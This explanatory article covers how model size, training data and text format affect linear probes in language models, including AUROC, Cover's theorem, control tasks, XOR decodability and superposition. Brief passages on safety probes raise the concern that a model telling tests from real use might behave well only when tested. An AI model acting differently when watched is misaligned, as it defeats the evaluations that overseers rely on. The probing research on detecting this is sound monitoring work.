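# How model size and training data determine whether a linear probe can read a concept in a language model

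## What a linear probe measures, and what "size", "data" and "format" mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes many thousands of internal numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers to sort texts into two classes, such as true and false statements. Probes range in accuracy from chance to almost perfect. Accuracy depends partly on the concept, but it can also depend on the size of the model, the text it was trained on, the number of labelled examples used to train the probe, and the layout of the texts being sorted.

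These influences matter because researchers often study small models in place of large ones. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, suggest that a safety team can probe a few small models, which takes little compute, and use the results to plan how many labels to collect for the large model it plans to monitor. But suppose a probe trained on fifty labels fails on a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model may be too small, its training data may have included the concept too rarely, or fifty labels may have been too few. Each explanation leads to a different forecast for the large model.

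*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. It called them probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method in language research, traces the idea in that field to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and other properties from word vectors.

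### From text to activations

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the vector at every position. An attention block gathers information from that position and the ones before it. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at the single position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

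h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector h at one layer and one token. The hidden width is the number of entries in this vector. Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers and a hidden width of 3,584, so a ten-token sentence produces 280 activations of 3,584 numbers each.

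Most probes read the activation at only one token and one layer, which researchers have to choose. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole input, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the activation at the punctuation mark that ends a statement. Wu and Wei present the statement as a user's message and read the activation at the last token of the prompt, which comes after the statement. Researchers usually try several layers.

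### Training a probe

The probe gives an activation the score

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of the activation and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Training sets w and b and leaves the model untouched.

Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It converts the score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and assigns a loss of −log p to each positive example and −log(1 − p) to each negative one. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the total loss stops falling, usually with a penalty on large weights. Difference of means needs no optimiser, because it sets w to the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

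For example, in a model with a hidden width of 2, two true statements might have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so difference of means gives w = (3, 1). Setting b = −9 puts the boundary through the midpoint of the means, (2.5, 1.5). The true statements then score 3×3 + 1×1 − 9 = 1 and 3×5 + 1×3 − 9 = 9, and the false ones score −4 and −6.

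Logistic regression gives a different direction. When a straight line can separate the classes and no penalty limits the size of the weights, it converges on the line that is farthest from the nearest points on each side. A support vector machine, one of the alternatives in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), finds that line directly. Here the line is where the first entry equals 2, which corresponds to w = (1, 0) and b = −2. The second entry gets no weight because it varies between the two false statements for reasons unrelated to truth.

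Marks and Tegmark count this as a weakness. If the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for an unrelated feature, logistic regression reduces the interference by tilting w away from the truth direction, which makes w a poor estimate of how the model encodes truth. Their difference-of-means probes classified about as well and found directions with more effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark also give a correction for test data of the same kind as the training data. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together within each class. In the example, this turns (3, 1) into (10, −4), and b = −19 keeps the boundary at the same midpoint.

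### AUROC, probe error and held-out testing

All three probes classify the four training statements correctly, but this is weak evidence that they read the concept, since a probe can fit accidental features of the examples it trained on. The fair test uses held-out examples, which the probes did not train on. Here are six, with each probe's score.

| Activation | Label | Difference of means | Widest gap | Corrected difference |
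|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | true | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| (3, 2) | true | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 1) | true | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| (2, 2) | false | −1 | 0 | −7 |
| (1, 1) | false | −5 | −1 | −13 |
| (0, 3) | false | −6 | −2 | −31 |

AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Three true and three false statements make nine pairs. Difference of means ranks eight of them correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The widest-gap probe wins eight and ties one, and a tie counts half, which gives 0.94. The corrected probe wins all nine and scores 1, although it puts one true statement below zero and would misclassify it. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the constant b makes no difference to it. (Six invented points cannot show which recipe is better in general.)

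Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe separates the classes but has the sign reversed. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.586 to 0.873 across eleven models for probes that distinguish a test from real use, on 400 items.

Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, so the three toy probes have errors of 0.11, 0.06 and 0. Wu and Wei prefer probe error because AUROC cannot exceed 1, which makes gains near 1 look smaller than they are. For example, raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error from 0.10 to 0.05.

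Linear decodability is how well a linear probe draws a distinction on held-out examples, using a weighted sum of the model's activations. It is a stronger claim that the model "linearly represents" the concept, in Marks and Tegmark's sense of having a direction for it, and a further claim that the model uses that direction.

A probe's test score can be inflated if near-identical texts appear in both the training and test sets. Wu and Wei avoid this by splitting their set of harmful and harmless requests by matched pair, and they keep 36,000 test examples per dataset apart from the training pool. Choosing the layer by its test score can also inflate the result. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes on an 80-layer model, the best of which were selected on one benchmark and then validated separately. Manek selects the layer with the highest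 AUROC and reports that score on the same benchmark, so those figures are probably slightly too high.

A probe's error also depends on how many labels it was trained on. As the number of labels grows, the error falls from 0.5 towards the model's error floor, the level below which more labels cannot reduce it. The half-way point is the number of labels at which the error has fallen half-way from 0.5 to the floor. For a model with a floor of 0.10, it is the number at which the error reaches 0.30.

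### Behavioural distinctions

Much of the safety research on probes concerns behavioural distinctions, which are differences between situations in which a model does, or should, behave differently. The standard case is the difference between true and false statements. Wu and Wei take facts from a public knowledge base and change a detail to make each one false. For example, they take the fact that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and change "Army" to "Marine Corps". Two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label are called a minimal pair.

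Another case is sycophancy, which means siding with a user over the truth. Wu and Wei turn the same facts into pairs of short conversations. In both conversations, a user states the claim and the assistant agrees, and the label is whether the claim is false. A probe can therefore do well on this dataset by detecting falsehood, without detecting flattery or deference.

Researchers also probe for whether a model distinguishes tests from real use, because a model that can do so might behave well only when tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task and match in style, length and topic, but one is written as a user's request for help and the other has wording that suggests a test.

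### Data

"The probe improved with more data" could mean four different things. Belinkov's notation separates the dataset used to train the model from the one used to train the probe, but the model's training data needs to be divided further.

Pretraining supplies most of the text. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the Qwen2.5 models learned from 18 trillion tokens. A model with only this training is a base model, and a copy saved partway through is a checkpoint. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers, just over 1 million for Qwen2.5, and use reinforcement learning to reward preferred answers. The result is a post-trained model, which follows instructions.

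Exposure is how often a particular fact or concept occurred in the model's training data. The total number of tokens is a poor guide to exposure. A corpus of trillions of tokens may include a great many statements that Paris is in France but only a handful of pages that mention one man's military service. Two corpora of equal length can differ greatly in content.

Probe labels are the labelled examples that train the probe, and they never reach the language model. Wu and Wei vary the number of labels from 32 to 1 million. More labels can improve the probe's estimate of w, but cannot add a fact the language model never learned.

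### Size

Size usually means the number of parameters. It can also mean hidden width, which determines how many weights a single-layer probe has, or depth, the number of layers. These three don't always increase together, as the table shows for the Qwen2.5 family. The widths up to 32B come from *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes coding models that share the Qwen2.5 design. The 72B width is that of the model's predecessor, reported in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

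| Parameters (billions) | Hidden width | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 896 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 1,536 | 28 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 36 |
| 7 | 3,584 | 28 |
| 14 | 5,120 | 48 |
| 32 | 5,120 | 64 |
| 72 | 8,192 | 80 |

The 7-billion-parameter model is 75% wider than the 3-billion one but has fewer layers. The 14- and 32-billion models have the same width, so a probe on one layer has the same number of weights for either model. Across the whole family, the parameter count grows about 144-fold, while width grows only ninefold.

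Parameter count is an even weaker guide to width and depth in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each token. The one in the Qwen2 family has 57 billion parameters, with 14 billion active for each token, but it has the same width and depth as the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

Size and data can also change together. Yang and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen2 model on 12 trillion tokens and the other ordinary sizes on 7 trillion, so the smallest model differs from the rest in pretraining as well as size. For the coding models, Hui and colleagues continued training Qwen2.5 models on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, which changed the data but none of the three measures of size.

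### Format

Format, in the everyday sense, is the layout of the text, such as a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a chat message or a bare sentence. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates format, meaning whether the prompt follows a rigid template or is free-form, from context, meaning whether the prompt is for testing a model or helping a user. The two are usually correlated, because tests tend to use templates and users tend to chat. This makes layout a format confound, which is a difference in layout, length, source or style that correlates with the label and lets a probe succeed without reading the concept.

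Format can also refer to the geometry of how a model's activations encode a concept. In the simplest case, the concept lies along a single direction, and moving an activation along w takes it from false to true. A concept may instead need several dimensions. Suppose the positive examples sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The label is positive whenever the two entries have the same sign, but a weighted sum of the entries can't recover it, so every possible w gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

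Values can also lie along a curve. If a model placed small, medium and large on a straight line, at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), no linear probe could separate medium from the other two. If the line bent so that medium was at (2, 1), a linear probe could separate it using the second entry alone.

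## Separability that comes from dimension alone

A linear probe on one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 weights, and one on Qwen2.5-72B has 8,192. Two classes are easier to separate in a space with more dimensions, so probe scores might rise across a model family even if the larger models had learned nothing more about the concept.

The argument works only if extra dimensions make both training and held-out examples easier to classify. A theorem from 1965 proves this for training examples, but it is harder to show for held-out examples.

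### Fitting arbitrary labels

Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two classes. For n points in d dimensions, and a probe with a constant term, the number of labellings that some probe fits perfectly is

C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d) ]

out of 2ⁿ possible labellings. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. Three points in a plane have eight labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a line can produce all of them. Four points have sixteen, of which a line can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the four points form a square, the two missing labellings are those that put opposite corners in the same class. With six points, the count is 32 out of 64.

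In general, a probe can fit every labelling when n is at most d + 1, and exactly half of them when n = 2(d + 1). At large widths, the fraction it can fit drops steeply from almost all to almost none around n = 2(d + 1).

| Model | Hidden width | Most examples for which every labelling fits | Examples at which half of labellings fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 897 | 1,794 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 3,585 | 7,170 |
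| Qwen2.5-72B | 8,192 | 8,193 | 16,386 |

Suppose someone labels 5,000 statements by tossing a coin for each. A linear probe on the 72B model can match every label, because it has 8,193 parameters, more than the number of statements. The chance that any linear probe on the 0.5B model can do so is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.

On new statements with new coin tosses, however, both probes would have an expected AUROC of 0.5. Cover's theorem concerns only the training set. Training accuracy therefore means very little when the number of labelled examples is below about twice the width, which is common. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) probed Llama-3-8B, which has a width of 4,096, for abstract concepts such as ambition and envy. Their dataset for investigation has about 5,800 training texts. A full-width probe could fit almost any labelling of that many points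 in general position, so only its test accuracy is informative.

The thresholds are upper limits because real activations often lie close to a surface of fewer dimensions, and a penalty on large weights makes random labels harder to fit. A probe's ability to fit random labels also can't explain results at very large label counts. Wu and Wei still find that larger models have lower held-out error at a million labels, which is nearly 140 times the half-way count for the 7B model's single-layer probe.

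### Held-out accuracy without learning

Higher dimension can also help a probe on held-out examples, for a different reason. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) consider a random feature map, which applies many nonlinear functions to its input, all chosen at random and never trained. They prove that if a quantity varies smoothly enough with the input, some weighted sum of enough random features approximates it on both old and new inputs.

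The proof first writes the quantity as an average over all the random features that could have been chosen, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A map with d features is a random sample from that collection, so a sample average approximates the full one, much as a poll approximates a population. Averaged over random maps, the squared error of the best readout obeys

error ≤ k K² R² / d

where k is the number of quantities to read out, K is a cap on the size of any feature, and R measures how large the weights in the average have to be. R is large for quantities that are not smooth. If K and R stay the same, going from a width of 896 to 8,192 lowers the bound about ninefold without any training.

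The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but a probe trained on fifty labels may not find them. Its smoothness condition is also hard to meet. For example, whether Bruce Darnell served in the Army or the Marine Corps is not a smooth function of the words in the sentence, and an untrained network has no record of it. A random map should be much better at separating inputs by properties that depend on which words appear, such as topic. Separability from dimension alone is therefore a bigger concern for those properties than for factual truth.

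### Linear world models

If a random map can pass a probing test, passing it does not show that the concept is prominent in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger property, which they call a linear world model. For an input x with underlying factors z(x), such as the positions of objects in a picture, the activation must have the form

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x)

where they first rescale the factors to be uncorrelated and have variance 1. W is a matrix, μ is a constant vector, and ε is everything else in the activation. The remainder ε must be uncorrelated with the factors, and its variance can be at most σ² times the variance that the factors contribute. When σ² is small, the activation is little more than a linear copy of the factors.

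Linear decodability requires much less. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated entries, each with variance 1, two of which are the factors. A linear probe can recover both factors perfectly, although they account for only 2% of the variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that can distinguish these situations. One of them, reverse predictivity, uses regression to predict the activation from the factors, the opposite direction from a probe. Its score, reverse R², is the share of the activation's variance that the factors explain. In the example, reverse R² is 0.02, while forward R², the share of the factors' variance that a probe explains, is 1. With r independent factors, reverse R² cannot exceed the share of the activation's variance contained in its r highest-variance directions.

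Spectral concentration measures how much of the variance in those strongest directions, the leading principal components, is linear in the independent factors. It uses as many components as there are factors, after rescaling them to equal variance. The third test, transfer, involves training a probe under one condition and testing it under another in which the same factors vary, such as a different drawing style.

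The team checked the tests in a simulation with two factors, whose values it drew at random from a square. It passed each pair of values through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small two-layer network. It left some networks at their random starting weights and trained others to output the two values, with or without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

By a width of about 100, forward R² was close to 1 even for the random networks, so an ordinary probe could no longer distinguish them from trained ones. Reverse R² could. It levelled off near 0.2 for random networks and stayed close to 1 for networks trained with weight decay. At a width of 1,024, training without weight decay gave 0.78, with the same perfect forward score. Training to report a factor therefore does not by itself make the factor dominate the activation. (The theory predicts that the random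 networks' score should approach 0 with width. The cosine functions were already about 25% linear in the factors, which may be part of the reason it did not.)

The other two tests weakened as width grew. Random networks' spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024, and their transfer scores approached those of trained networks. This matters for language models, whose widths are usually in the hundreds or thousands.

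So far, the tests on real models all involve vision. In DINOv3-B/16, an image model with activations of 768 numbers, probes recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with a forward R² of 0.88. An untrained copy of the architecture scored 0.33, or 0.66 after the team tuned the probe's penalty, so a badly tuned baseline can exaggerate the effect of training. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Training clearly added structure, but the activations were far from a linear copy of the positions.

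From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The probe read the positions more accurately from the larger models, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of the variance in those models' representations. This could be because the extra dimensions helped the probe, or because the larger models had learned more about other parts of the picture.

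Reverse R² is hard to interpret on its own. On two standard image benchmarks, untrained networks had higher reverse R² than trained ones, even though probes on the untrained networks did worse. The untrained activations varied along only a few directions, so a small number of factors could explain much of their variance.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Another approach measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. The probe had to give each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. Their control task gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar didn't help with this task, so the probe had to recognise each word and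 memorise its tag.

Unlike labels assigned by coin toss to separate examples, the memorised tags carry over to held-out sentences, because the same words appear there. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Activations | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
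| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 on the control, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. When Hewitt and Liang restricted its weight matrix to rank 10, so it could use only ten combinations of the activation's entries, control accuracy fell to 64.0% and real accuracy only to 97.0%.

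The untrained network in the last row places random layers on top of ELMo's learned word vectors. Its probe accuracy is within 0.3 points of layer 2's, so high tagging accuracy requires almost no learned use of context. Probes on the untrained layers seem to rely more on recognising individual words than probes on the trained layers do. Hewitt and Liang also describe earlier experiments in which trained and untrained networks scored almost equally when the probes had many labels to train on, but trained networks scored higher when labels were scarce.

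Control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task of the same kind, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, but another analysis in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain a random labelling, and that control accuracy therefore measures the probe alone. This seems right, because if an activation clearly identifies the word, the probe only has to learn which label goes with each word.

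*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. But selectivity needs adapting for a concept such as truth. If each statement appears only once, a control probe trained on randomly labeled statements scores at chance on held-out data, so selectivity is just the truth probe's accuracy above chance. A more informative control assigns the random labels to something that recurs.

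*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes take activations from a model's step-by-step solution and predict whether copying them into a run without those steps leads to the right answer. Copying works more often from earlier positions, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the activations and success. The probes trained on the real labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

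As simpler baselines, Abdelwahab and colleagues train probes on shuffled labels or on activations from random input tokens, then test them on the real test set. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the original probe relied on a real relationship between activations and labels. They also compress the activations with principal component analysis and report good accuracy from probes with fewer than 80 weights. For probes of that size, Cover's half-way count is at most about 160 examples, while their training sets contain thousands.

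Controls with shuffled labels or random inputs can't rule out that a probe succeeds because random features happen to carry the concept. A probe on an untrained network with such features would also fail with shuffled labels and succeed with real ones. Only a comparison with an untrained network addresses this, and it has to use the same architecture, width and probe tuning.

### The XOR puzzle

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If a model stores the features along two separate directions, their four combinations are arranged like the corners of a square, with each XOR class on one diagonal. No straight line can separate the two classes, so a linear probe can read the XOR only if the activations also vary in a further direction that tracks it.

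Surprisingly, linear probes often recover the XOR of two features even when a language model has no obvious use for it. In one test, each statement says which country a city is in and starts with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half the statements contain the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with a width of 5,120, linear probes recover the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly on held-out statements. They also recover the XOR of two unrelated word choices at the end of random text, where the first word is "true" or "false" and the second is "banana" or "shed".

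Dimension alone does not seem to be the cause. With 5,120 weights and about 2,400 training statements, a probe could fit any labelling of the training set, but this would not help it classify new statements. Probes trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights test whether random features would help. The copy has the same width and many of the same statistics, but nothing the model learned. Probes on it can still read the speaker's name and the word "not", because each word keeps a distinctive vector. On the XOR they reach at most 75% accuracy, which a probe can get by detecting whether at least one of the features is present, since that gives the right answer in three of the four cases.

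Some baseline scores in the shuffled model were below 50%, which is about what a probe with nothing to learn should score. This is probably because the dataset is small. If a random split puts most of the true statements about India in the training set, the ones left for the test set are mostly false, and a probe that learned to associate India with truth will do worse than chance.

There are several possible explanations for the XOR result, but none is established. The model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and in thousands of dimensions a probe can use a small but systematic difference. Early layers may also compute many combinations of features that later layers might use. Or the model may represent each feature redundantly, since small random networks made XORs readable when their inputs repeated each feature many times. The effect also may not be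 universal. In a preliminary test with another model and product reviews, probes scored above 90% on the individual features but no more than 75% on their XOR.

Whatever the cause, a linear probe can decode the XOR, but there is no sign that the model uses it. The XOR is also faint. In LLaMA-2-13B, the name and the word "not" align with two of the three directions of greatest variance, while their XOR becomes visible only from about the sixth direction onwards.

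The faintness of XOR directions may be why probes generalise at all. Suppose we train a truth probe only on statements without "not". On those statements, truth and the XOR of truth with "contains not" have the same labels, so the probe gives weight to both directions. On statements with "not", the XOR labels are the opposite of the truth labels. If both directions were equally strong, their contributions would cancel and accuracy would fall to 50%. In practice, truth probes in LLaMA-2-13B transferred well from Alice's statements to Bob's, but less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

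### Separating free readout from learned structure

The most useful number for comparing model sizes is the gap between probe scores on a trained and an untrained model of each width. Dimension could explain the trend if both scores rise together, but if the trained score rises while the untrained one stays flat, something the larger model learned must be contributing. A simpler check is to compare single-layer probes on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have the same width, so dimension could not explain a reliable difference between them.

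A high score on the three tests of Kutluozen and colleagues would be further evidence of learned structure, but a low score is much harder to interpret. Language models represent many concepts, so a well-learned one could still account for a tiny share of the variance. The tests also give scores that are too low for concepts whose directions overlap with those of others.

Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that a factor stored faithfully along a curve also scores low. Days of the week are a plausible example. Some language models arrange them in a circle, and moving an activation around the circle changes the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. If the activations consisted only of seven evenly spaced points on a circle, reverse R² would be 0.33 with the days numbered 1 to 7, but 1 with each day described by its two coordinates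 on the circle.

The result therefore depends on how the researcher writes down the factor. Kutluozen and colleagues found that this choice determined whether the trained or the untrained network had the higher reverse R² in two of six comparisons on image benchmarks. They suggest adding methods that allow for curvature, and they interpret a low score as ruling out only a linear world model of the chosen factors.

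## How limited width and feature frequency could govern decodability

A model with a hidden width of 896 has room for at most 896 directions at right angles to one another, but the text it processes has far more properties worth tracking, from the language of a page to the names of individual people. The main theory of how model size and training data act together is that the model therefore stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A feature here is a property of the text that adds its own direction to the activation. Under superposition these directions have to overlap, so a probe that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. If this overlap limits what probes can read, a rare concept should be hard to read in a narrow model and easier to read in a wide one.

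### The toy model of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on invented data. Each input is a list x of feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

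Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the total of the squared errors on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance, so errors of the same size add more to the total when the feature is more important.

A network with five features to represent in two dimensions stores more of them as they become sparser. If all the features are always active, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions and drops the least important one. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

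The pentagon arrangement works only if features are sparse enough that they are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, so a fully active feature adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels this, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are fully active, they add 0.62 to its reading, and the constant cancels only half of that.

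A feature can have its own direction, share dimensions with other features, or not be represented at all. Representing a feature reduces the error on it but adds interference, and the best option switches abruptly as importance and sparsity change.

Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks. The toy network receives its features as input and only has to reproduce them, whereas a language model computes features from text and is trained to predict the next token. The toy model is now the starting point of a theory, and the evidence about language models comes from later work.

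### The arithmetic of interference

If a model of width d stores each feature along a random unit vector, the overlap between two features is the dot product of their vectors. The square of this overlap averages 1/d, because the squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1 and each has the same average. A typical overlap is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.033 at a width of 896 and 0.011 at 8,192.

To test for a feature, a linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The feature contributes 1 if it is present. Each of the k other active features contributes its overlap with that direction, which may be positive or negative and has variance 1/d. Since the variances of independent quantities add, the total noise has variance k/d and a typical size of √(k/d). A threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong answer when the noise exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction, and a normal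 distribution gives the probability of this error.

The least certain number is k. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimated it for Pythia-410M, an open model with a width of 1,024. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a middle layer, about 218 of the roughly 28,700 directions in use were active at a time. The table gives results for k = 218 and k = 50.

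| Active features | Width | Noise | Threshold error | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 896 | 0.24 | 1.7% | 0.001 |
| 50 | 8,192 | 0.08 | under 1 in 10 billion | about 0 |
| 218 | 896 | 0.49 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 218 | 8,192 | 0.16 | 0.1% | about 0 |

The calculation assumes random directions, independent features and equal strengths. None of these holds exactly in a trained model.

Feature directions need not be random, and a probe can point in a different direction from the feature it reads. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The two directions overlap heavily, but a probe with weights (1, −1) scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a feature's direction and its best probe can be nearly at right angles. A trained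 probe can therefore beat the figures in the table by tilting away from the features that interfere most.

Garg and colleagues also study the worst case, in which linear probes have to work for every combination of k active features. If 50 overlaps of typical size all have the same sign, they add up to k/√d instead of √(k/d). This is 1.67 at width 896 and 0.55 at 8,192, enough to cross the threshold even in the wider model. To keep the worst case small, width must grow roughly as k², and they prove that no arrangement of the features avoids this. A non-linear decoder needs a width of only about k log(n/k) for n features. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width that linear probes need, but only about doubles it for the best non-linear method. Ordinary text may never contain the worst combinations, so the average case is probably the better guide to a probe's AUROC.

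Features also aren't independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network like the 2022 toy model on real text, with one feature for each of 10,000 words. The network recovered "Beatles" poorly when it was the only word in the input, but much better alongside the words that usually accompany it. In 81% of held-out passages that contained "Beatles", interference from the other words improved the reading. A probe might therefore detect a rare concept through the features that usually occur with it. This would not help on minimal pairs, where those features are the same in both texts.

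### Why rare features should need more width

Differences in feature strength lead to the joint prediction about size and data. If a feature's direction has length s, its presence adds s to the reading along that direction, while the noise stays at √(k/d). The probe's success depends on the ratio of the two, s√(d/k), so a feature half as strong needs four times the width to be read equally well. With 50 other active features and s = 0.25, the probe error is 0.23 at a width of 896 and 0.01 at 8,192. A full-strength feature would be almost perfectly readable at both widths.

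Training favors frequent features over rare ones. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) work this out in *Emergent phases of superposition* for the toy model with thousands of equally important features. If the network drops a feature, the resulting error grows with the feature's frequency and does not depend on width. If the network stores the feature, other features add noise to its readout, and this noise shrinks as width grows. In a narrow network, the noise would cause more error than dropping many of the features, so the network drops them. As width grows, it stores more features, roughly in order from the most frequent to the rarest.

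When all features are equally frequent, the network stores every one above a width of about

k log(n/k)

multiplied by a constant of order 1, where n is the total number of features and k the average number active. With n = 10,000 and k = 50, the expression gives 265. Unequal frequencies raise the required width, because the rarest features come last.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, earlier distinguished two regimes in a similar toy model. Under weak superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, and its loss depends on the total frequency of those it leaves out. Under strong superposition, it stores nearly all features with some overlap, and its loss falls in proportion to 1/width for a wide range of frequency distributions. Frequent features have longer directions than rare ones in the 2025 model and slightly shorter ones in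 the 2026 model, but they are subject to less interference in both.

If a narrow model has dropped a feature, a probe cannot recover it however many labels it is trained on, unless the feature can be inferred from related ones. If the model instead stores the feature faintly, a probe in the narrow model should do somewhat better than chance, and the error floor should fall gradually as width increases.

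More exposure to a concept could help in two ways. In the theory, raising the concept's share of the training text makes the concept worth storing at a smaller width. Training for longer on the same mixture raises the number of occurrences but not the share, so it helps only if the model has not finished learning. The toy networks provide little evidence about the effect of longer training because they train on unlimited fresh data until they stop improving. Liu and colleagues did not study how loss depends on the amount of data or the number of training steps.

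Prieto and colleagues' word network gives the prediction some support from real word frequencies. With 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder.

Explained variance probably understates what a classifier could read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses two sparse features that share one dimension. If the activation is the first feature's value minus the second's, no linear decoder can explain more than half the variance of either. But a probe only has to detect whether the first feature is present. Except in the rare cases when both features are active, the activation is positive when the first is present and zero or negative when it is absent, so the AUROC is close to 1.

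### Tests in language models

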